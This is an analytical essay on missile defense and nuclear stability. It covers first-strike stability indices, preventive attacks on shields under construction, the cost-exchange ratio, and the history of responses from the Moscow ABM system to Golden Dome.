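Kent and his colleagues then gave each superpower a shield that could stop a set number of warheads. In one of their examples, each side can stop 3,800. The Soviet Union has 5,000 warheads accurate enough to destroy silos, and if it strikes first, 1,200 of them get through the American defense. The United States is left with 800 warheads in silos and 3,000 at sea, exactly the number that the Soviet shield can stop. If the Soviet Union waits, the United States can fire all 5,000 of its missile warheads, and 1,200 land. Kent called this position conditional survival, meaning that the country survives, at least as far as ballistic missiles are concerned, only if it strikes first.

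The United States is not in that position, because none of its 1,500 silo-destroying warheads would penetrate the Soviet shield and 3,200 Soviet warheads would land in reply. Equal shields thus give the two sides unequal incentives to strike first, as they did in the Office's calculations. Given the forces of the 1980s, the RAND analysts concluded that the United States would have to build its defenses nearly twice as fast as the Soviet Union to keep the Soviet side out of conditional survival.

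They also calculated the index for many combinations of American and Soviet shields. Stability was fairly high with no defenses. It was also fairly high when both sides had very strong defenses, since neither would suffer much, and when only one side had them, since that side would suffer little and the other terribly whichever fired first. Stability was lower between these extremes, in what Kent's RAND memoir calls a "sinkhole", where the American shield could stop about 4,000 to 6,000 warheads and the Soviet one about 2,000 to 5,000. There, each side could greatly limit the damage to itself by firing first. Kent recalls that a senior official of the Strategic Defense Initiative said "This is where we want to be" while pointing near the lowest point on the chart.

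Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that first-strike stability was robust at the time, but that nationwide missile defenses would generally erode it if either superpower deployed them in competition with the other's offensive forces. They found that some level of defense might handle accidental launches, unauthorized attacks and missiles from third countries without undermining stability, but that the planned first phase of the American deployment seemed to exceed that level. They also concluded that any attempt to move to a world in which defense dominated would depend on both sides keeping effective bombers, which can retaliate when a shield stops the missiles.

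The other findings are less alarming because stability was robust. Both countries had so many survivable weapons that a first strike offered little advantage, and a small defense would have changed that only slightly. Kent and colleagues also found that the types of weapons and how each side based them mattered more than their number, so cutting arsenals alone could make a first strike more attractive. Cuts would matter more with a shield in place, because fewer surviving warheads are easier to stop.

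Kent's index measures first-strike stability, which depends on the weapons. He distinguished this from crisis stability, which also depends on stress, false information and misjudged intentions, and which he did not think anyone could quantify. By his index, sending submarines to sea and putting bombers on alert makes both sides safer, because a side whose forces can survive an attack has less need to hurry. But the index includes the thresholds and leaves out q, the suspicion itself. A rival that saw submarines leave port and interceptors go on alert might conclude that an attack was coming.

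### City shields, orbital weapons and automatic firing

The way a country builds its defense can add to the pressure to fire early. The Office of Technology Assessment described three cases.

A defense that covers only cities leaves the owner's missiles exposed. The enemy then has a strong reason to destroy them at the start of a war, and the owner has a strong reason to launch them before that happens, with a shield to stop part of the retaliation. The Office thought the Soviet Union might end up in this position if it deployed interceptors like those around Moscow more widely. Each site could protect only a fixed area, so Soviet leaders would have to choose in peacetime whether to defend cities or silos.

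Defending missiles and bombers, unlike defending cities, reduces the pressure to strike first. Schelling noted that a defense with an even chance of saving Chicago from a very large bomb is discouraging, and that forcing an enemy to triple its attack on the city may only produce a larger attack. A defense that forced the enemy to triple its attack on bombers and missiles could make surprise much harder and leave enough weapons to retaliate. A government confident that it could retaliate has less need to react quickly to a report of an attack that may be false.

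Weapons in orbit raise a different problem, because an interceptor that can hit a missile may also be able to hit another interceptor. If two countries had orbital shields, and each shield was vulnerable only to the other, the country that fired first might destroy its opponent's shield and keep its own. Suppose each side would suffer 50 percent damage in a war if both shields survived. Neither would then gain by going first, and the preemption threshold would be 100 percent. If instead the side that fires first suffers 10 percent damage and its victim 90 percent, the threshold is 11 percent, although the two shields are still equal. The Office called this situation extremely unstable and found it hard to predict whether a fight between the shields could be kept from spreading to silos and cities. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to Reagan, made a defense's ability to survive attack one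 of his conditions for building it.

When only one side has weapons in orbit, the danger is less symmetrical, but the rival may still want to disable them early in a crisis. The owner, expecting this, may feel that it has little time left to benefit from its shield. If both sides have shields that would fail against a first strike but stop a weaker retaliation, the country that strikes first gains, even if the shields have the same specifications.

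The third difficulty is speed. A boost-phase interceptor must launch so soon after the missile that no president would have time to consider the evidence. The Office concluded that such a system would need some form of automatic command. A malfunction, or an event the programmers had not foreseen, could then start a chain of action and reaction between the two countries' nuclear forces. An interceptor that hit nothing might do no harm, but one that destroyed a satellite or a test missile could look like the start of a war.

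Some analysts thought automation might help. Programming the system would force planners to decide in advance how it should respond, and leaders without automation would have just as little time to deal with the same events. The Office accepted that automation might help but pointed out that planners can include only so many contingencies. Planners must also decide in peacetime how much evidence is enough for the system to respond, and that standard may be wrong for the crisis that occurs.

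### Whether leaders would decide this way

All of this assumes that a leader in a crisis compares expected losses. In another RAND study, *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, Davis (1989) argued that analysts overemphasized the condition of the weapons. Davis wrote short stories in which leaders plausibly decided to launch a first strike, reviewed psychological research on errors of judgment, and sorted the decisions by the reasoning behind them. Most of the paths to a first strike involved desperation and fatalism more than calculation. A leader might feel that total war was inevitable and imminent, that the enemy was almost certain to go first, or that the losses from going second would be unbearable.

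The first two of these beliefs correspond closely to very high values of q, and the third to a low ratio of C1 to C2. The study therefore changes the explanation of how leaders arrive at these values more than it changes the rule. It suggests that people under great stress ignore small probabilities, exaggerate the merits of the option they favor and see the enemy as purely malevolent. They may focus on the worst case for the option they reject and the best case for the one they choose.

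Other factors could make preemption less likely. Davis observed that political leaders are seldom overawed by technical military calculations, that many seek a range of advice, and that they care enormously about avoiding the destruction of even a small part of their country. Staff procedures can also slow a rash decision. But these habits might not last through a nuclear crisis, and leaders might have delegated some decisions to commanders who think mainly about completing their missions.

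The study proposed reminding leaders that their nations could not survive a general nuclear war, whoever fired first. A partial shield makes that message harder to believe. Even if the shield works poorly, a desperate leader who thinks striking first is the only chance of survival, however small, can cite the interceptors as the reason that chance exists.

Paul Chrzanowski, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had a different reservation about the calculations. In *Impact of a Reduced Nuclear Weapons Stockpile on Strategic Stability* (1991), he cautioned that models of nuclear exchanges address only a narrow class of questions about stability. He thought their detailed results mattered less than their main lesson, which he called self-evident: countries should base their nuclear forces where they can survive an attack. That supports the RAND analysts' general conclusion more than it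 supports any particular value of their index.

Uncertainty about a defense can make an attacker more cautious, as the Office of Technology Assessment accepted, but the effect depends on whose defense is uncertain. If the victim has a shield, the attacker cannot tell how many silos its warheads will reach, so its expected C1 and its threshold both rise. If the attacker has the shield, doubt about it restores only part of the caution that the shield removed. An owner who thinks the 44 interceptors are equally likely to work as designed or to fail completely has an average C1 of 21 and a threshold of 21 percent. That is much safer than the 2 percent threshold of an owner who is sure they will work, but it is still only about half the threshold with no shield. A rival that plans for the worst may still prepare for an owner that would attack on a 2 percent suspicion.

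*Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements* (Canavan, 2001) examines uncertainty about which side would get the chance to fire first. In one case with equal forces and no defenses, a government's loss is 0.33 if it strikes first, 0.74 if it strikes second and 0.38 if there is peace, because each government counts an undamaged enemy as a loss. A government would enter a confrontation only if it thought its chance of firing first was above about 88 percent. But once the crisis has begun and it has an opportunity to fire, a government that expects the enemy to strike otherwise compares 0.33 with 0.74 and attacks. A shield that reduced the loss from striking first would make governments more willing to enter a confrontation and more willing to fire first once in one.

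## Preventive attack while a defense is under construction

A government can fear a rival's missile shield even if it doesn't expect war soon, because the finished shield may leave it much weaker. While a leader considering preemption in a crisis may have only minutes to decide, one considering a preventive attack has months or years, and can use that time to negotiate, build more missiles or see whether the shield works.

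### Why the owner's promises are hard to believe

The shield's owner could promise never to exploit it. War is costly, so both sides would be better off with a promise they could rely on than with a fight. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) gave essentially two reasons why governments sometimes fail to reach such bargains. They may hide or exaggerate their strength and resolve, or they may be unable to commit to keeping the bargain. He attributed preventive war to this inability, known as the commitment problem, rather than to the growth of a rival's power in itself.

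The state building the defense may sincerely promise not to exploit it, but no court or police force can hold its government, or a later one, to that promise once the rival can no longer retaliate. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* points out that both governments would prefer a guarantee to a war, but both know the guarantee would be worthless after the shift in power.

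*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains when a rising country's promises must fail to prevent war. The country that is stronger for now could use its power to lock in a good outcome. To prevent this, the rising country has to promise it at least as much. If the shift in power is large and fast enough, the rising country will want to break that promise later. The stronger country foresees this and fights while it can.

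Suppose two countries divide something worth 10 units a year, such as influence over a region, and one of them is building a shield. Its rival could secure a share worth 80 units in total by fighting today, but only 10 once the shield is finished. If the builder will finish within a year, it has to compensate the rival for a loss of 70 in that year and has only 10 to give. Promises about later years do not help, because the builder will then have no reason to keep them. If the work takes ten years, the rival's position worsens by only 7 units a year, which the builder can cover from each year's 10. A shift of this size therefore leaves room for a bargain only if it happens slowly enough.

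Powell found the same mechanism in preemption. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain that a government that holds back in a crisis gives its opponent the advantage of striking first, which amounts to a large and very fast shift in power.

To reassure the Soviet Union, Reagan also suggested that the United States might share its defensive technology. His defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, said the offer proved that Washington was not seeking a capability to win a nuclear war. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that many people doubted that the sharing would or should ever happen. The more the Soviets knew about the system, the more easily they could defeat it, so the United States would have had a good reason to withdraw the offer once it had built the shield.

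### When an attack on an unfinished shield would pay

Suppose a preventive attack would cause the rival 60 units of harm, including harm from any war that follows, and being disarmed would cause it 100. Being disarmed here means that the shield works and its owner uses it to attack or dictate terms. If the rival estimates the chance of being disarmed at p, its expected harm from waiting is 100p, so attacking is less harmful only if p is above 60 percent. A rival that puts p at 30 percent therefore waits, since it expects 30 units of harm from waiting, while one that puts p at 70 percent expects 70 and attacks.

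The 60 percent threshold is harder to reach than it looks because three things must all happen: the owner has to finish the shield, the shield has to work against the rival's future weapons, and the owner has to exploit it. A rival that thinks each is 90 percent likely, given the ones before it, puts p at 73 percent and attacks. If it thinks each is 80 percent likely, p is 51 percent and the rival waits.

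The longer a shield takes to build, the less likely its owner is to finish it. Suppose a treaty, a change of government and a lack of money together have a 10 percent chance of ending the program each year. The owner then has a 73 percent chance of finishing a shield that takes three years, but only a 21 percent chance of finishing one that takes 15. A rival certain that a finished shield would work, and that the owner would use it, should attack in the first case and wait in the second.

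Cheap countermeasures lower p, the chance that the shield will work. If the rival that puts p at 70 percent can spend 5 units on decoys and extra missiles that reduce it to 20 percent, its expected loss from waiting is 25 units.

Waiting also lets the rival learn whether the shield will succeed. Suppose it will know in two years and could still attack then, at a loss of 65. It would need to attack only if the shield were going to succeed, which has a 70 percent chance, so its average loss from waiting is 45.5. But a finished defense may be able to protect itself, which would increase the loss from a later attack. If that loss would be more than about 86, the rival does better to attack at once.

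The example also assumes that an attack ends the danger. If the owner could rebuild, so that the attack only halved the danger, the rival would lose 60 by attacking to avoid an expected loss of 35.

A government might also find a form of attack that brought it smaller losses. In *Possible Soviet Responses to the Strategic Defense Initiative*, a RAND catalog prepared for the US Air Force, Lewis (1986) imagined a Soviet "preventive campaign" against a partly deployed American system. The Soviets might attack space-launch sites and use special forces to damage radars, antennas and fuel plants. If the first satellites were partly experimental, the Soviets might only need to interfere with them enough that American engineers could not tell how well they worked. Lewis thought such attacks might stay below the level at which the United States would escalate. American officials might find it hard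 to justify a strong response if they knew who was responsible but the public did not. A raid that ended the program and lost the attacker 10 would be worthwhile whenever p exceeded 10 percent.

Lewis did not estimate how likely any of this was. But he thought the Soviet Union was very unlikely to attack just as the United States was about to complete a highly effective shield, because it would much prefer to deal with the defenses earlier and would have plenty of opportunities during the long construction. He noted an uncomfortable precedent from before Pearl Harbor, when Japanese officials who favored war argued that American industry would eventually make victory impossible, so Japan had to act as soon as it could.

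### The "window of vulnerability"

If one country is unusually exposed for a limited time, its rival has a reason to act before that time ends. American strategists of the late 1970s called such a period a "window of vulnerability". They feared that a Soviet first strike could soon destroy America's land-based missiles.

The Soviet Union began deploying missiles with several separately aimed warheads in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. In 1976 Team B, a panel of outside experts reviewing the CIA's evidence, concluded that Soviet missiles were more accurate than the agency believed. Critics of the SALT II arms treaty, many of them associated with the Committee on the Present Danger, took up the argument. By the end of the decade, people in the American debate often assumed that the Soviet Union could soon destroy about 90 percent of the American land-based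 missiles by firing only 210 of its own 1,400. The United States would then have lost its only missiles accurate enough to hit Soviet silos. If it used its submarine missiles against Soviet cities, the Soviet Union could destroy American cities in return, so a president might decide not to retaliate.

American officials expected the window to open in the early 1980s and close later in the decade, when new American missiles would be ready. Former secretary of state Henry Kissinger spoke of five to seven perilous years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Vulnerabilities*. The magazine added in 1981 that no Soviet authority had endorsed the idea.

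Soviet records that became available after the Cold War do not support it either. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) uses the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who had advised the Communist Party's leadership on the defense industry. American intelligence had estimated that the improved missiles tested from 1977 onward would land half their warheads within 220 to 280 meters of the target. In Soviet flight tests, the figure was about 400 meters. The tests also covered a shorter distance than an attack would, so the missiles would probably have been less accurate in a war.

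That difference had a large effect on the number of silos a strike could destroy. If a warhead destroys a silo whenever it lands within a distance R, and half of all warheads land within a distance C of the target, the chance that one warhead succeeds is

1 − 0.5^((R/C)²)

Suppose R is 300 meters, the attacker aims two warheads at each silo, and every missile works. If C is 250 meters, the strike destroys about 86 percent of the silos. If C is 400 meters, it destroys about 54 percent, and more than three times as many missiles survive to retaliate.

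In 1978 American intelligence predicted that by 1988 only about 17 of the 1,000 American silo missiles could survive a Soviet attack. In 1985 the Pentagon still said that part of the Soviet SS-18 missile force could destroy more than 80 percent of the silos. Podvig calculated that in 1991 the Soviet Union barely reached the capability that American intelligence had credited it with a decade earlier. He also found that the Soviet buildup was meant mainly to produce missiles that could survive an attack and retaliate, although he did not consider the program benign.

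The false alarm had lasting effects. In 1983 a presidential commission reported that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible, but by then fear of one had helped win support for new American missiles. It also helped prepare the way for the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American shield that worried Soviet leaders in turn. The United States adopted a policy of being ready to launch its silo missiles while under attack. The policy was supposed to be temporary, but Arms Control Association's *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers* reports that it is still in effect.

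Former Soviet officials said in interviews that the poor protection of these same silos had convinced their high command that the American missiles were first-strike weapons, according to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. Each side took the same weakness as a sign that the other might attack. A government estimating how soon a half-built shield will work could make errors as large as these, and could overstate p by a wide margin.

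### What governments did about unfinished shields

No state is known to have attacked another's missile defense program to stop its completion. The United States had the first opportunity, when the Soviet Union was building its system around Moscow in the 1960s. American military planners prepared to attack the system, but only as part of a general nuclear war.

The American war plan of about 1968 aimed missiles first at the early-warning radars and then at the radars and interceptors near Moscow, to clear a path for the rest of the attack. It used more than 100 land-based missiles as well as some from submarines. The Federation of American Scientists estimates the total at about 130 warheads, with a combined yield of about 115 megatons. Kristensen, McKinzie and Norris found in *The Protection Paradox* (2004) that American planners treated every part of the system as a high-priority target.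 According to Bruce Blair, a former Strategic Air Command officer, plans late in the Cold War aimed 69 warheads at one new radar outside the city (Unredacted, *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites*, 2017). The shield made the area around Moscow a much more important target in any war, but it did not lead the United States to start one.

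No Soviet plan to attack the American Safeguard system during its construction has come to light. Nixon's government had planned twelve sites, but only one, in North Dakota, ever opened. The Army declared it fully operational on September 28, 1975, and Congress voted almost immediately to close it. If the Soviet Union had gone to war over Safeguard in 1969, it would have taken an enormous risk to stop a program that American politics and a treaty ended within seven years.

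The Strategic Defense Initiative was a more serious test, because Soviet leaders accused the United States of trying to take away their ability to retaliate. Reagan also announced it while the United States was modernizing its nuclear forces and preparing to put new missiles in Europe. But Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, found that in 1983 neither the Soviet leadership nor the military appreciated the scale of the program. A Soviet commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov then judged that prototype laser and other directed-energy weapons were unlikely to be ready before about 2000. The Soviet government approved research on its own defenses in 1985 and countermeasures in 1987.

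Soviet projects included space mines and ground-launched interceptors designed to attack satellites, including those of an American missile defense. If the projects had succeeded, Soviet leaders could have attacked an orbital shield during its construction, but there is no known Soviet plan to do so in peacetime.

Russia came closer to an explicit threat in May 2012, when the United States and its NATO allies were building missile defenses in Eastern Europe. General Nikolai Makarov, chief of the Russian general staff, said Moscow would decide to use force "pre-emptively" if the situation worsened. The Washington Times (2012) understood this as a threat to strike the sites before they were operational. An attack on unfinished sites would have been preventive in the sense used here, though Makarov's condition suggests that he may have had a crisis in mind. Time reported him as saying that missile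 defense creates the illusion that a country can launch a disarming strike "with impunity". The Russian defense minister said the same day that talks on the issue were "close to a dead end", according to CTV News' *Russia threatens preemptive strike on NATO missile shield*, so the threat may have been meant to apply pressure. The United States finished its sites in Romania and Poland, and Russia attacked neither during construction.

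### Attacks on nuclear weapons programs

Governments have been more willing to attack nuclear programs than defenses under construction. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor that Israel believed would produce material for bombs. Lewis used that raid as the model for a possible Soviet attack on an American shield. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities.

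President John F. Kennedy and his advisers also considered stopping China from getting a bomb by bombing its nuclear sites or sending covert paramilitary teams against them, according to *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000). Kennedy's aides and CIA officials discussed preventive military action with senior officials from Taiwan, according to the National Security Archive (2001). The United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

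A State Department study had meanwhile argued that a Chinese bomb would change little. *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (The Diplomat, 2017) quotes its argument that even Chinese intercontinental missiles would not remove the "basic asymmetry" between the two countries. The United States would probably still face border wars and small military probes, and its existing policy of nuclear deterrence could deal with them. The secretary of state, Dean Rusk, received the study favorably. In the terms of the worked case, the study argued that waiting would do much less harm than the advocates of an attack assumed.

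Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons when they were attacked. Israel and the United States risked retaliation with missiles and proxy forces, but not the destruction of their major cities. If the attacker's loss from such an attack is 5 instead of 60, attacking is worthwhile at any p above 5 percent, as long as the attack works. By contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union both had large nuclear arsenals while they were building shields.

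### Why nobody attacked the shields

No country that was unable to retaliate has quickly built a shield, so these cases cannot show what another government would do about one. The Soviet Union's ability to retaliate is probably the main reason the United States did not bomb the Moscow system, and the American arsenal protected Safeguard and the Strategic Defense Initiative in the same way. The ability to retaliate also explains much of why governments have treated missile defenses differently from nuclear programs, though the Chinese case shows that a government may hold back even when its target has no nuclear weapons.

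The slow growth of the shields also mattered. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that major weapons take several years to develop and deploy, so each side tends to plan for the largest force the other might have several years later. This can make planners overreact, but it also leads them to start responding long before the danger arrives. Slowness cannot be the whole explanation, since nuclear programs also take years. A nuclear program, however, ends in a sudden change, when a country acquires its first bomb. An additional group of interceptors usually changes the balance much less, so there is seldom an obvious last moment to attack.

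Rivals could also counter a shield without attacking. CIA's *The Soviet Negotiating Position on SDI*, a 1987 paper, reported that Moscow had little confidence that it could compete with the United States in space-based defenses over at least the next decade. Expecting to fall behind like this can motivate a preventive attack. But the Soviet Union was working on antisatellite weapons, better ballistic missiles, bombers and cruise missiles, and the countermeasures it approved in 1987 were mostly inexpensive and relied on proven technology. In the worked case, spending 5 units on countermeasures made the expected loss from waiting much smaller than the loss from war, because it reduced the danger from 70 to 20 percent. If it had reduced the danger only to 60 percent, the expected loss from waiting would have been 65 units, still more than the loss from attacking.

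## How rivals offset a partial defense, from the 1960s to Golden Dome

A rival with cheap countermeasures has little reason to attack an unfinished shield. It can let the owner build the shield, get past it for less money than the owner spent, and still be able to do as much damage as before. This is much safer than a war, but the owner faces a larger or more varied arsenal than the one the shield was meant to stop.

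### Four ways past a shield

The simplest countermeasure is more warheads. A rival can build new missiles, or it can add warheads to missiles that have room for them, which is quicker and costs much less. The United States and Russia both have warheads in storage and missiles that carry fewer than they could. A boost-phase defense makes this less effective because it destroys a missile with all its warheads aboard, but every later layer has to intercept the warheads one by one.

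Decoys are even cheaper, since the rival pays for a light object while the owner pays for one or more interceptors to attack it. But the rival cannot test its decoys against the owner's real radars and infrared sensors, so a cautious government may prefer real warheads, which work even if the owner's sensors are excellent.

A rival can also attack the sensors. A shield may have hundreds of interceptors but only a few large radars, and the interceptors are of little use without the radars. For this reason, American planners put the radars around Moscow at the top of their target list.

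Finally, a rival can go around the shield. The interceptors in Alaska and California defend against ballistic missiles coming over the North Pacific and the Arctic. They cannot stop a cruise missile near the ground or a glider in the upper atmosphere, and a missile that approaches from the south avoids most of the radars. Each new route calls for a different kind of defense, so one new weapon may force the defender to pay for a new layer.

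### The cost-exchange ratio

The cost-exchange ratio is the cost of stopping one more warhead divided by the cost of adding one. If it is above 1, the rival can undo an improvement in the shield for less than the owner paid for it.

Suppose a rival has 100 missiles with one warhead each. The owner buys 400 interceptors at $50 million each, enough to fire four at each warhead. If each interceptor succeeds 55 percent of the time, as in the earlier example, about four warheads land instead of 100. The rival then builds 185 more missiles at $60 million each. The owner can fire two interceptors at each of 115 warheads and one at each of the other 170, so about 100 land again.

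| Stage | Rival's warheads | Owner has spent | Rival has spent | Warheads landing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 100 | $0 | $0 | 100 |
| Owner builds a shield | 100 | $20 billion | $0 | 4 |
| Rival adds missiles | 285 | $20 billion | $11 billion | 100 |
| Shield fails completely | 285 | $20 billion | $11 billion | 285 |

The two countries have spent $31 billion, and the country with the defense is in as much danger as it was at the start. But if its interceptors share a hidden flaw, or the rival destroys its main radar, almost three times as many warheads land as would have if neither country had built anything.

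The owner could return to four interceptors per warhead by buying another 740 for $37 billion. About 12 warheads would still land instead of four, because the shield would stop the same share of a larger attack. At this level of protection, each extra warhead costs the rival $60 million and the owner $200 million, or 3.3 times as much. If the owner settled for two interceptors per warhead, which would stop 80 percent of warheads, it would pay only 1.7 times as much as the rival.

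Decoys could make the costs far more lopsided. For $5 million a missile, or $500 million in all, the rival could fit nine convincing decoys to each of its original 100 missiles. The owner's 400 interceptors would then face 1,000 objects, and about 78 of the 100 warheads would land. But the decoys would gain the rival nothing if the owner's sensors could pick out the warheads.

A ratio above 1 does not always mean that the defender loses. A rich country may be able to spend three times as much per warhead as a poor rival for as long as the rival keeps building, which is part of the case for an American defense against North Korea. The ratio also leaves out whether the rival wants to respond. Between countries of roughly equal means, though, it indicates which will give up first, and Nitze made a favorable ratio another of his conditions for building a defense.

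### Kent's study and McNamara's speech

In 1964, two decades before he devised his stability index, Glenn Kent led a study of "damage limiting" as an Air Force officer in the Pentagon's research and engineering office. The term covered any combination of shelters, air and missile defenses, and strikes on Soviet weapons that would keep more Americans alive. Kent compared what the United States would have to spend to save a given share of its population with what the Soviet Union would have to spend to undo the effort. The Soviet Union could do so for less, and the American disadvantage grew as the share to be saved rose.

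A simplified case explains the pattern. Suppose 100 cities of equal value each have their own short-range interceptors, which never miss and cost the same as a warhead. The defender is willing to lose 30 cities and has just enough interceptors to limit its losses to that number. If the rival buys 30 more warheads, it can aim one more at each of 30 cities. The defender does not know which 30, so it must add an interceptor at all 100, spending 3.3 times as much as the rival. The ratio would be 10 if the defender were willing to lose only ten cities, and 1.7 if it were willing to lose 60. Even with perfect interceptors, then, the last cities are the most expensive to save. Interceptors that can cover many cities from one place reduce this disadvantage, but they have to work in space, where decoys are most effective.

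McNamara, who had commissioned work of this kind, presented the conclusion to the public in a speech on September 18, 1967. He argued that if the United States built a heavy defense against the Soviet Union, the Soviets would add enough offensive weapons to cancel it, and both countries would have spent enormous sums to end up where they began. He estimated that a heavy American system would cost $40 billion, but he said his main objection was that nobody knew how to build a shield that no missile could get through. He would gladly spend several times that amount on such a shield, he said.

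McNamara also described how caution and poor information could start such a race even if neither side had aggressive intentions. In 1961 the United States had no reliable evidence of Soviet plans, so it prepared for the largest force the Soviets might build. The Soviets built a smaller one, which left the United States with more missiles than McNamara thought it needed, and he supposed that the Soviet Union was now building more in response. He spoke of a "mad momentum" in the development of nuclear weapons.

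Soviet leaders did not accept the argument at first. When McNamara put it to Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin at the June 1967 summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, Kosygin answered that defending one's people was moral and that offensive weapons were the problem. Reagan appealed to the same intuition in 1983.

### The Moscow system and multiple warheads

By the time of the speech, the United States had already decided to counter a Soviet shield with missiles that could each release several warheads at different targets, and it was developing them. These warheads are known as multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs). The United States first flight-tested the missiles in August 1968 and began putting them into service in 1970. It eventually put three warheads on each of 550 land-based missiles and about ten on each of 496 submarine missiles, roughly 6,600 in all.

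The Soviet defense around Moscow, which helped to justify the new American force, had 64 launchers. If every interceptor had destroyed a warhead, the system would have stopped about 1 percent of that force. The response was so large because American officials were reacting to the shield they thought might come next, and in the mid-1960s many of them expected a nationwide one. Some suspected that a chain of sites near Tallinn, in Soviet Estonia, was its beginning. The intelligence agencies argued for years about the sites, which turned out to be for shooting down aircraft.

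The Moscow system was only one reason the United States chose multiple warheads. In his history of the decision, *Making the MIRV*, the political scientist Ted Greenwood also traced it to the Air Force's and Navy's wish to cover more Soviet targets, and to engineers who had learned to release several satellites from one rocket. Penetrating a Soviet defense was the argument that most easily united these groups. Later events support this reading. The ABM Treaty capped the Soviet defense in 1972 and so removed the strongest official reason for multiple warheads, yet the United States kept installing them. The Soviet Union began to deploy its own in 1974, although the treaty had left it with almost no American defense to overcome.

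Britain's response depended much more clearly on the Moscow system. Its missile force consisted of four submarines, of which it could count on having only one or two at sea, and its nuclear planners wanted to be sure of hitting Moscow. To get past the Soviet shield, Britain spent about £1 billion, a very large sum for a country of its size, on Chevaline, which replaced one of the three warheads on each submarine missile with decoys and other devices to confuse the radars. Chevaline entered service in 1982. The Moscow system was too small to matter to the United States but mattered a great deal to Britain, a smaller nuclear power, and the same difference would reappear with China.

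### Soviet plans against the Strategic Defense Initiative

In the 1980s, the Soviet Union had to plan against a shield that had not been built. Its engineers worked on antisatellite weapons, tougher missile skins to resist lasers, better decoys, and engines that would burn out sooner.

Faster-burning engines are one efficient countermeasure. Suppose an orbital interceptor flies at 5 kilometers per second and starts one minute after the missile does. If the missile burns for five minutes, the interceptor has four minutes to reach it and can cover about 1,200 kilometers. Shortening the burn to three minutes leaves the interceptor two minutes, enough to cover about 600 kilometers. Halving the distance cuts the area each satellite can guard to a quarter, so the defender needs roughly four times as many satellites. The rival only has to change its rocket motors, which it would eventually replace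 anyway.

One Soviet project, Albatross, aimed to evade the shield with a nuclear glider that would fly in the upper atmosphere, below the reach of interceptors in space. The Soviet Union collapsed before engineers could finish the glider, but the work continued in Russia and eventually led to a weapon called Avangard.

The Strategic Defense Initiative had a larger effect on arms control than on Soviet spending. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev nearly agreed to very deep cuts in nuclear weapons. The talks failed because Gorbachev insisted on confining the American program to the laboratory and Reagan refused. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped requiring limits on the program as a condition for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and the two men signed one that December. Growing Soviet confidence in cheap countermeasures probably made this concession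 easier. In 1991 the Soviet Union also signed a treaty to cut long-range weapons, but warned that it might withdraw if the United States left the ABM Treaty.

The episode therefore supports half of the cost-exchange argument. The Soviet Union found that it could offset the planned shield for less than the shield would cost, but it did not add thousands of warheads to do so, perhaps because the United States never deployed the system.

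### Russia's new weapons and China's silos

The United States gave notice in December 2001 that it would leave the ABM Treaty. Putin called this a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. In May 2002 he signed a new agreement to reduce each country's deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200. Russia offset the American move by abandoning START II on June 14, 2002, the day after the withdrawal took effect. That earlier treaty would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles, which are the cheapest warheads for a country like Russia to add.

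Russia responded openly on March 1, 2018, when Putin presented a series of new nuclear weapons and linked them to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. Most of them are designed to evade American missile defenses. The heavy missile Sarmat is supposed to be able to reach the United States over the South Pole. Avangard is a glider that maneuvers on its way to the target, Burevestnik is a cruise missile whose nuclear engine is meant to give it almost unlimited range, and Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo.

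Russia did not need any of these weapons to defeat the American defense of 2018. With 44 interceptors, the United States could have stopped about 24 of Russia's roughly 1,500 warheads. Russian planners were presumably looking decades ahead, as American planners had done with the Tallinn system. The speech also came less than three weeks before a presidential election, and new weapons are good for national prestige. Russia put its first Avangards into service in December 2019, but only in small numbers. In October 2025 it said that it had tested both Burevestnik and Poseidon.

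China had much more to fear from a small American shield. When the United States left the ABM Treaty, China had only about 20 missiles that could reach the continental United States, each with one warhead. If China had fired them all against the 44 interceptors in the earlier example, without using decoys and without first losing any missiles to an American strike, about four would have landed. American officials said the shield was for North Korea, but it could also be used against Chinese missiles.

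China has since put multiple warheads on some of its older missiles. In 2021 researchers using satellite images found three fields with about 300 new silos in China's northern deserts. That summer China also tested a weapon that flew around the world before releasing a glider, a flight path that could approach the United States from the south. By the Pentagon's estimates, China's stockpile grew from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2024. If China launched 200 of them on single-warhead missiles, about 176 would get past the 44 American interceptors, so it has already more than offset the present American system.

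### Golden Dome's scope and price

Golden Dome could change that calculation if the United States built all of it. Trump's order covers cruise missiles, gliders and other aircraft as well as ballistic missiles, so the system is meant to block several of the routes that Russia and China have been opening. In May 2025 he said it would cost $175 billion and take three years, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026).

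The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) attributes about 60 percent of its $1.2 trillion estimate for Golden Dome to interceptors in orbit. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes the CBO report's explanation of their cost. Firing two shots at each of ten missiles requires 20 satellites within reach of the launch sites at every moment, and keeping 20 there takes 7,800 in orbit, or 390 for each one in range. The satellites fly so low that air drag brings them down after about five years, so keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years would take about 30,000 satellites at an average of $22 million each.

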